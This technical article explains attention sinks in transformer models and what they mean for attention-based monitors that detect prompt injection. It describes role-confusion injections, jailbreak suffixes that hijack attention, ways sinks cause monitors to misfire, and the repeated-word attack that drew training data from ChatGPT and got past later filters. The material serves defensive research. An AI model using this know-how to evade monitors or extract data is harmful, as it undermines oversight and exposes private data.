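# Attention sinks, adversarial tokens and attention-based detection of hijacked language models

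## How attention works and how it can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, then software picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again. The standard design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented as a system for machine translation. Its core operation is attention, which lets the network draw on earlier words as it processes each word. It usually draws heavily on a few of them and hardly uses the rest.

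Attention gives each token a numerical weight, and anyone with access to a model's internals can read these weights while the model runs. This makes them attractive for detecting attacks. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an email in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. If the instruction draws attention away from the user's request, a monitor could raise an alarm before the model writes anything. This assumes that the weights reflect which text influences the model, but in several well-documented cases they are misleading.

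### Tokens, layers and heads

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original transformer) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The stack can have anywhere from 12 layers to 96 or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

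Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a chicken didn't cross the road "because it was too tired". "It" means the chicken, but would mean the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide". These models process text from left to right, and each token has access only to itself and the tokens before it, so the vector for "it" cannot include information from "tired" or "wide". To be useful, it has to include information from both nouns. Only the last token of a prompt has access to the whole prompt, which makes it the natural place to read attention from.

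Within a layer, several attention heads do this work in parallel, eight of them in the original transformer. Each head has its own learned parameters, so different heads can pick up different relationships between words. A head begins by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors per token:

- The *query* represents the token as the one that the head is now updating.
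- The *key* represents it as an earlier token, for comparison with the current one.
- The *value* holds the information that the token supplies to the update.

### The softmax formula

To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. A function called softmax then converts the scores $z_{ij}$ into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weights determine the mix of values $v_j$ that the head puts out:

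$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{z_{i\ell}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

If four tokens have scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 61. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.89, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. The exponential magnifies differences, so a token that scores three points higher than another gets about 20 times the weight.

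Suppose an attacker replaces the second token, which scores 1, with one that scores 4. The first token still scores 4, but its weight falls from 0.89 to 0.48 because the new token also gets 0.48. The weights must sum to 1, so when one token gains weight, others lose it. A monitor might therefore detect an adversarial token by tracking the attention on the legitimate instruction. The same constraint means that a head must distribute its full weight even when no earlier token is relevant to the current one, which is part of the reason attention sinks form.

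### Weight and contribution

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) explains that each token's contribution to the output is its weight multiplied by a transformed vector, which is its value vector after one more learned matrix. A weight of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that the token supplied 89% of the result. If the transformed vector is tiny, even a large weight adds almost nothing. Suppose the first token above has a weight of 0.89 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while the second has a weight of 0.04 and a vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of about 0.09 and 0.2, so the second token adds more than twice as much despite its smaller weight.

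Kobayashi and colleagues used 992 Wikipedia passages to check how much this matters in BERT, an older transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Separator tokens, full stops and commas received remarkably large weights, but their contributions were generally small. Heavily weighted separators tended to have short vectors (the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69), while ordinary tokens showed almost no correlation (−0.06). This fits an older, puzzling observation that changing the weights on separators didn't affect BERT's predictions.

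BERT is not a chat model, but the same pattern also appears in Llama 3 8B, a left-to-right model. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the model's first token attracts heavy attention weight, while its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

A detector that uses only attention weights therefore measures one of two factors, but it may still work. If the weight on the user's instruction reliably drops whenever an attack succeeds, the drop is a useful signal whether or not it contributes to that success. However, the detector then relies on a correlation, and an attacker who can break that correlation can evade detection.

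One can also measure contributions directly. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, take a stretch $T$ of the prompt and add up everything it contributes, over all heads in a layer, to the last token before the reply. Call that sum $Y_T$, and call the layer's total attention output at that position $Y$. The stretch's dominance score is

$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

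If the whole prompt is divided into stretches, their scores sum to 1, as weights do. Unlike a weight, a score can be negative, which happens when a stretch's contribution opposes the total. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a stretch a hijacker of the context if its score is markedly higher than the others.

### How a chat prompt is laid out

A language model receives a chat as one unbroken sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* stresses, although the chat appears on screen as separate messages. Software merges the messages according to a template, adding special marker tokens to show where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. In the template for Gemma 3 and earlier Gemma models, given in Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, a user turn consists of an opening marker, the word "user", the message and a closing marker. The prompt ends with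 another opening marker and the word "model", after which the model writes its reply. These older versions have no separate slot for a developer's standing instructions, so the developer puts them in the first user message. Gemma 4 adds a system turn for these instructions and a pair of markers that enclose the results of tools such as a weather service, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

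Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, divide such a prompt into structural tokens, instruction tokens and data tokens. For the email example, the order might be this:

| Part of the prompt | Content | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural tokens | Start-of-text token, opening marker, role name | The application |
| Instruction | A request to summarise the email below | The developer or the user |
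| Data | The email, with any instruction hidden in it | Whoever sent the email |
| Structural tokens | Closing marker, then the marker and role name that open the reply | The application |

Because every token belongs to one of the three kinds, the shares of attention that go to structure, instruction and data also sum to 1 in each head. Suppose a head gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a hidden command raises the data share to 0.35, the other two shares must fall by a total of 0.15. The whole drop may come from the instruction, which would halve its share. But if it comes entirely from the structural tokens, the instruction's share stays at 0.3, and a monitor that watches only that share won't detect the change.

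The markers are also meant to convey authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the intended order: system prompts outrank user messages, and tool results should inform the model without commanding it. The softmax formula doesn't enforce this order, so a model has to learn it in training, and it learns it imperfectly. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise, from a model's hidden states, which role's markers surrounded a piece of text. They then placed an entire conversation inside user markers, including passages in the style of the model's own private reasoning. On average, the classifiers still gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so the style outweighed the markers. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this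 role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The programmer Willison (2024) complained in a blog post that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The two attacks share many techniques but have different victims.

A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. The attacker is typically the user (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). A prompt injection targets a task that someone else has set. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) represents the model's input as a system prompt, a user message and a set of data segments. The model should follow the first two and treat the data only as content. An injection succeeds when the attacker's text overrides those trusted instructions. Making a translation tool write computer code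 is an injection, even if the code is harmless. The "grandma" trick wraps a forbidden request in a story about a grandmother. When the model has no system prompt, this is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override. An attack can also be both a jailbreak and an injection.

Researchers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis include "direct" injections, in which the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's system prompt. *LocalAlign* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the system's and the user's commands are benign and fixed and the attacker can alter only the data. Attention monitoring suits this narrower case best, because the trusted instruction and the untrusted data occupy known positions and a monitor can compare how much attention each receives. Qin and colleagues explicitly require the defender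 to know which tokens are which for their detector to work. A jailbreak has no such division between trusted and untrusted text, since the same user writes both the forbidden request and the trick that comes with it.

### Three anomalies

*Attention sinks* are tokens, usually the first in the prompt, that receive a large share of attention though they carry little meaning. *Attention dilution* occurs when relevant tokens receive a smaller share of attention because the prompt contains more irrelevant ones. *Hijacking* occurs when one part of the prompt supplies most of what attention adds to the representations of the last tokens before the reply. That part can be, for example, a string of gibberish that an attacker found by automatic search.

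The first two can leave little attention for the text that matters. *FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) measured where attention went during ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, on a 4,096-token record of a conversation with tool use. Averaged over all 28 layers, five tokens at the sink received 30.1% of the attention from the model's responses, while the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results together received 13.5%. This is one sample from one model, but it suggests that a monitor tracking attention to the instruction may have to detect changes in a small share of the total.

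### Scoring an alarm

A detector gives every input a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Some detectors use a quantity that falls during an attack, in which case the score is that quantity with its sign reversed. The *true-positive rate* is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that do.

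Say a detector scores four attacks at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless emails at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold decides what kind of alarm this is:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. In the example, the attack scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairings of an attack with a harmless email, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0.

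Qin and colleagues point out that the ordinary false-positive rate covers only clean inputs, so it leaves out some harmless ones. An email containing an injection that the model would have ignored still counts as an attack, and blocking it counts as a success, even though the user loses a summary that would have been fine.

A detector with a high AUROC can also be useless in practice. A detector that scores 1% of harmless inputs above every attack and the other 99% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.99. But an operator who cannot accept a 1% false-positive rate would have to set the threshold so high that the detector caught no attacks. Many operators cannot accept that rate when nearly all their traffic is harmless.

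## The first token as an attention sink

The name "attention sink" comes from an attempt to save memory. As a model writes, the software running it stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the vectors for the latest thousand or so tokens. When Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, the model's predictions became drastically worse as soon as the first tokens dropped out of the cache.

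"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" measured how dropping the first tokens from the cache affects perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model's predictions leave open. When Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, its perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. The model needed tokens in the opening positions, but their content hardly mattered, since replacing the first four with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

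The softmax formula explains why removing the first token can disrupt a model. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the text. Deleting the first token makes each remaining weight ten times larger, because the weights must again sum to 1. Values that contributed little to the output now dominate it, and this happens in many heads at once. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues saw heavy attention to the first token in every layer above the bottom two. The effect of removing it varied widely between models. When a 2,048-token cache lost its opening tokens, perplexity rose from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B, but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B.

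Xiao and colleagues' remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps four opening tokens in the cache permanently. Models then ran stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster than with a method that recomputes the recent window for every new token, but they still could not use text that had left the cache. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the models needed several opening tokens because their training passages had no consistent first token. Llama-2's developers had added a start token before cutting the text into passages, so most passages opened with an arbitrary word. To test this explanation, they trained several 160-million-parameter models. The one trained with a dedicated learnable token at the start of every passage needed only that opening token.

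### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues count an attention head as having a sink if the tokens of a passage give the first token an average weight above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink, as do 77% of those in the older GPT2-XL. On sequences of random tokens, the figure for Llama 3 8B is still 91%. The training that turns that base model into a chat model also makes little difference. Sinks appear even in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters.

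Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps to find out when attention sinks form. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, then strengthened. Models trained on much less text didn't develop them. Sinks can also form at positions other than the first. When every training passage had the same fixed token in second or third place, the sink formed there.

The most informative of these experiments test what a sink token supplies. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero, creating a slot that could absorb attention weight without contributing to the output. About 73% of heads then had a sink in this slot and none had one on the first token, while the model predicted text as well as before. They then gave the slot a fixed nonzero value vector. As they increased the vector's length, weight on the slot disturbed the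 output more, and the sink moved back to the first token. They conclude that a sink acts as a *key bias*, a constant that attracts weight whatever the current query is, and that it works because its value is small.

They also removed the constraint that forces weights to sum to 1. In sigmoid attention, each score $z_{ij}$ becomes a weight on its own:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}}}$$

With sigmoid attention, a head can give every token a weight near zero. In the small models, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that the weights added up to 1, the share rose to 30%. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without this division reduced the share from 45% to 2.5%, but predictions were slightly worse (a validation loss of 3.10 against 3.07).

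### How the first token becomes a sink

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama-2-7B singles out the first token. Attention to that token is low in the earliest layers and jumps around layer 2. The paper describes this process in four steps.

1. *Averaging.* The first token has nothing before it, so each head's output for it is simply its own value vector. Every later token gets a weighted average of several value vectors, and averaging evens out differences. If the entries of the value vectors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$. Ten equal weights reduce the variance to a tenth. Only a token with a single weight of 1 keeps all of it, as the first token always does.
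2. *Amplification.* After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through a feed-forward network, which processes tokens one at a time. In layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, a few neurons in this network have exceptionally large parameters. One of them, neuron 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. It feeds its output into a handful of entries in the token's vector, which become enormous. Researchers call such values *massive activations*.
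3. *Rescaling.* Before the next attention step, the model rescales each vector to a standard size. In the first token's vector, a single entry is now about 263 times the average, so rescaling leaves a vector that points almost entirely along one axis. It does so whichever word the text begins with.
4. *Matching.* Each head in layer 2 computes the first token's key from this nearly constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In many heads, almost every query points in roughly the same direction as that key, and the first token gets a high score from nearly every later token.

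Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama 3 8B attracts high attention even though its key is unusually short, because the angle between the key and the queries is small. The token's value vector is also short, so heads draw little content from it.

Li and colleagues tested the first step by blocking the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and that token became a new sink. Increasing the variance of the token's attention output also made it a sink, but increasing only the output vector's length did not. The blocking and variance experiments also worked in Llama 3 8B. The researchers say a long run of one repeated word can set off the same amplification, because averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variance.

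Massive activations may matter less than this chain suggests. When Gu and colleagues gave heads the zero-value slot, the slot became a sink and the model had no massive activations. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found that a sink can form before the sudden extreme activation. They date a sink to the first layer in which at least half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Qwen3, the extreme activation came at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, but the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of them and at layer 7 for the other 40.

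Yang and Song report a broader change in the hidden states, the vectors that tokens carry from layer to layer. The variation among a prompt's tokens becomes spread differently over the vectors' directions, most clearly two to three layers before the sink. A classifier that predicted from current attention whether a sink would form in the next layer had an average precision of 0.857, and adding information about this spread raised it to 0.913. How well the spread predicted sinks varied between sets of prompts. Editing the spread directly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

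### Why models learn sinks

The simplest explanation, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, is that softmax makes a head distribute its full weight even when nothing is relevant, so the head learns during training to put the surplus where it does no harm. The first token works because every later token can attend to it.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its weight on it. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-text token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in their example and the start token has the shortest. Attending to the apostrophe therefore changes the current token's vector a lot, while attending to the start token barely changes it, which in effect turns the head off.

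Barbero and colleagues think sinks do something more general, which is to slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer blends tokens' vectors, and after many layers over a long text the vectors may become too similar to be useful. They derive a bound on how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\,\bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

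Here $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can magnify a change. A path is a chain of tokens that the change can travel along, one step per layer. At each step, $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for what a token carries over from its own previous state. If a sink takes 80% of the attention weight, only 20% remains for all other tokens, and the reduction compounds with each layer. The sink can't pass the change on, because the first token never receives information from later ones.

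The bound predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found both. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text cut into passages of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token passages had essentially no sinks, and those trained on longer passages had many more. In the Llama 3.1 family, they counted only heads whose average weight on the start token was at least 0.8, a stricter threshold than Gu and colleagues used. These made up 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

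Their direct test is less convincing. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model when they had removed the start token. But removing the token may have damaged Gemma, which could make it unstable for reasons other than faster mixing. In their own small models, when training had always put the start token first, deleting it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The trend with size isn't universal either, as Gu and colleagues saw it in only one of the five model families they compared.

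### What the necessity theorem proves

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a theorem about the idea of an off position. The proof concerns an artificial task modelled on heads like the one that reacts to apostrophes. Each input has a start token without content, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

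The theorem covers models that consist only of softmax attention, with one head per layer, and it measures a model by its worst error over all possible inputs. For any $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, if a one-layer model's worst error is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model gives the start token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at *every* non-trigger position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer gives the start token such a weight at one or more non-trigger positions, without identifying which.

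In the one-layer case, the attention weights at a non-trigger position sum to 1, yet the output must be zero. If much of the weight falls on ordinary tokens, the output can be zero only if the model maps those tokens to values near zero. But the model uses the same mapping at the trigger, where it must output the average of those same tokens. The start token has no content to output, so the model can set its value to zero without losing information.

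Ran-Milo also shows that the task doesn't require a sink once the weights no longer have to sum to 1. ReLU attention turns every negative score into a weight of exactly zero. A one-layer model with ReLU attention can solve the task without error while giving the start token no weight at non-trigger positions. The proof for softmax extends to other mechanisms whose weights have a fixed minimum sum, provided that adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that normalising sigmoid attention brings sinks back.

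No language model has to solve this task perfectly, so the theorem doesn't establish that Llama or GPT-2 must have sinks. But if a head needs to be able to do nothing, a developer who penalises its attention to the first token and keeps plain softmax will either impair that ability or move the sink elsewhere. In deeper models, the theorem allows many heads to have no sink. Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers of four heads on the task, and one of the heads gave the start token almost no weight.

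### Removing the sink with a gate

Developers can also keep softmax and add a separate off switch. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing wherever its attention went. They compared several designs in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token:

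| Design | Average attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| Gate on the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Gate on the output that ignores the input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Gate on the output that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

In the last row, a gate that can't close improves the model's predictions somewhat but leaves the sink almost intact. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that can close depending on the current token, as we would expect if sinks exist to give heads a way to switch off. The gate on the values cut the largest activations from an average of 1,053 to 125, yet the first token still received nearly 30% of the attention, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations.

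Results from gated models are evidence against the strongest version of the mixing argument. Barbero and colleagues call sinks "necessary for effective long-context learning", but models with gates handled long inputs at least as well as those without. Qiu and colleagues used YaRN to extend the usable input of two models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Models may still need to limit mixing, as Barbero and colleagues argue, but a sink is only one way to do it, since a closed gate also limits mixing. Gating doesn't contradict the theorem either, because Ran-Milo lists gated attention among the designs without sinks.

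Li and colleagues suppressed sinks by rescaling each head's output to a standard size, which removes the variance difference that starts their four-step chain. A rescaled head can't switch off by producing a small output, so if sinks existed only to provide an off position, we would expect it to need a sink as much as before. Yet attention to the first token fell sharply and the models learned faster, with a validation loss of 2.74 against 2.78. But these models had only 152 million parameters, and it isn't known whether the method works in large ones.

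### Different circuits in different models

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 builds its sink differently from the four-step chain in Llama-2-7B. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, and the first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a few massive activations. Each head also adds a constant, the query bias, to every query. This bias matches the key that those activations produce, so every token's score for position 1 gets the same large boost.

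They disabled or swapped one part after another while the model processed 300 excerpts of ordinary language, mathematics problems and code. The measure is the average weight on position 1 in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Exchange the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
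| Exchange the raw position signals instead | 0.557 |
| Erase the identity of the first token | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Disable the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Disable three random columns instead | 0.563 |

So the sink in GPT-2 depends on position information processed by the first feed-forward network, and it doesn't matter which word comes first. But sinks also form in models that lack some of these components. Many models with sinks have no query biases. Gu and colleagues trained models without any position signal, and 20% of the attention heads still had sinks. Sinks also form in transformers without feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces sinks in all models, and that sinks form during training from whatever components are available. A fix that removes the sink in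 one model may therefore have no effect in another.

The explanation is incomplete even in GPT-2, because the first token keeps 45% of its usual attention weight after the query biases are removed. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards.

### Sinks that appear later or move

Sinks can also form later in a text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for these in 11 model families by giving the models long worked solutions to mathematics problems, as described in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*. In DeepSeek-14B, the start token and the two chat-template tokens after it were sinks through most of the network, but tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 also became sinks. These later tokens looked like any other token until layer 22, where the feed-forward network turned their vectors towards the direction of the start token's vector and they began to attract attention.

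Wong and colleagues call these *secondary sinks*. They can occur anywhere in a text, usually on tokens that carry little meaning, and they last between 2 and 22 layers. Each attracts less attention than the start token, and they appear in the middle layers, where the start token's share is lowest. Besides DeepSeek-14B, the models with secondary sinks were Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, QwQ and the mathematical versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. CodeLlama and several other families had none, and Wong and colleagues don't know why. Further training on mathematics seems to create or strengthen them, since they were weak or absent in the small Qwen2 models but prominent in the corresponding Qwen2-Math models.

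In diffusion language models, even the main sink moves during generation. These models revise a whole sequence over many passes instead of adding one token at a time, and each token can draw on text on both sides. Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, tracked the sink's position throughout generation. It stayed near the beginning of the sequence in the left-to-right models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but drifted from earlier to later positions in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream.

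These moving sinks also seem less important. Myrzakhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which blocking the strongest sinks in diffusion models did little harm. Their own evidence is weak, because when they deleted half of LLaDA's parameters, disregarding sink tokens in choosing which to delete raised the average score on eight benchmarks only from 52.7 to 53.2 with one deletion method and by 0.02 points with another.

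### Why concentration is not an alarm signal

In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of the heads give the start token an average weight of 0.8 or more. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever one meaningless token takes most of a head's attention would therefore fire on practically every harmless prompt. Exempting the first position isn't enough for models with secondary sinks. A long email or web page could contain several harmless tokens that suddenly attract attention in the middle layers, as a hidden instruction might.

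Sinks can also cause false alarms in a detector that tracks only the attention on the user's instruction. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the start token, 0.12 to the instruction and 0.08 to an email. On another harmless prompt with a stronger sink, the shares are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The instruction's share has halved without any attack. Its share of the attention outside the sink is 60% in both cases, so a detector could use that figure instead. The results of Yang and Song suggest that such shifts are realistic in early layers, where one prompt may already have produced a sink and another may not. A threshold tuned on one model also won't necessarily suit another, especially a gated model in which the first token gets only 5% of the attention.

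Some detectors therefore work better if they leave structural tokens out of the calculation. This removes the start token's sink from the score, but any secondary sinks in the email or web page remain.

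## Repeated words and other attacks that use sinks

Some unusual inputs create sinks where ordinary text rarely does. In the best-known case, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). ChatGPT repeated it several hundred times, then drifted into other text, which was often nonsense. A small fraction of the replies contained word-for-word copies of training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the attack made ChatGPT release training data 150 times as often as it normally did.

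Around the time the paper came out, OpenAI began to block prompts that repeat a single token. ChatGPT also started to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms, as 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. In January 2024, *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) found that repeated sequences of several tokens still drew memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI widened its filter later that month.

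Drifting has persisted in some models despite these filters. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts of this kind to Llama 2 70B, which stopped repeating the word in 78% of cases. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (October 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still drifted, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. Leaks of training data are much rarer than drifting. The same paper cites an earlier test of Gemini 1.5 Pro in which 44% of 3,750 replies drifted, but only 0.35% of the tokens in the drifting text were verbatim training data.

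### How a repeated word becomes a sink

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the circuit that makes the first token a sink. In Llama-2-7B, the repeated tokens in a long run of "the" received about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of a normal sentence does. Their hidden states also grew with the length of the run, until they were about as large as the start token's.

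The circuit matches Li and colleagues' account of Llama-2-7B, in which neuron 7890 reacts to a token whose attention output is unmixed. Yona and colleagues add that heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself.

A token deep inside a long run does have others to attend to, but nearly all of them are copies of itself, so its output is almost unmixed too. Suppose $k$ tokens of instruction come before $n$ copies of a word with value vector $v$. The head's output for the last copy is a weighted average of the instruction's value vectors $v_j$ and $v$. Its distance from $v$, the output for the word on its own, has an upper limit:

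$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j v_j+\Big(1-\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j\Big)v-v\Big\rVert\;\le\;2r\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j\;\le\;\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, and $\delta$ is a constant that limits how far attention scores can differ. If all scores are equal, a five-token instruction gets 5% of the attention when 95 copies follow it and 0.5% when 995 do. The last copy therefore looks more like a first token as the number of copies grows.

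Yona and colleagues extend the proof to any number of layers. As the run grows, the model's final vector for the last copy approaches the vector it would compute for that word with nothing before it. This suggests that the model drifts into unrelated text because the request to repeat has lost its influence, so the model continues as if a new document had just begun. The theorem concerns infinitely long runs, but 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" were enough to show the convergence in Llama-2's first attention layer.

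Producing a sink took 450 repetitions of a word in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama-2, runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" never became sinks, and Yona and colleagues don't know why.

### The test and the repair

Yona and colleagues tested whether a few neurons caused the oversized hidden states by setting those neurons' output to zero while the models read one word repeated many times. The hidden states shrank for both the start token and the repeated tokens in all four models, which is good evidence that the circuit behind the ordinary sink also produces the extra ones.

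Their repair preserves the first token's sink. While the model reads a prompt, the patch records the sink neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, and copies that value to every later position, including those the model writes itself. This prevents any other token from activating the neuron. Yona and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on three patched models and call the changes negligible. Llama-2's scores changed by −0.2 to +1.0 points. But all five of Mistral's scores fell, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and Llama-1 lost 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

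The evidence that the patch stops the drifting is weaker, since it consists of example outputs without a success rate. The evidence linking sinks to leaked training data is weaker still. Yona and colleagues say they can't explain how sinks would cause a leak. Their main example is a passage about 3D printing that Pythia-12B produced in response to 50 repetitions of "as". The passage paraphrases a web page in the training data but doesn't copy it.

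Counting repeated words would catch the basic attack but not every variant, because Yona and colleagues also produced sinks in Llama-2 with different tokens that the same first-layer head handles. A monitor inside the model could check whether the sink neurons respond strongly at any position after the first token. This should take little compute, but harmless repetition, such as a spreadsheet column of zeros, might also trigger the monitor.

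Ko and colleagues found a different warning sign in the model's predictions. They measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{u} p_{t,u}\log p_{t,u}$$

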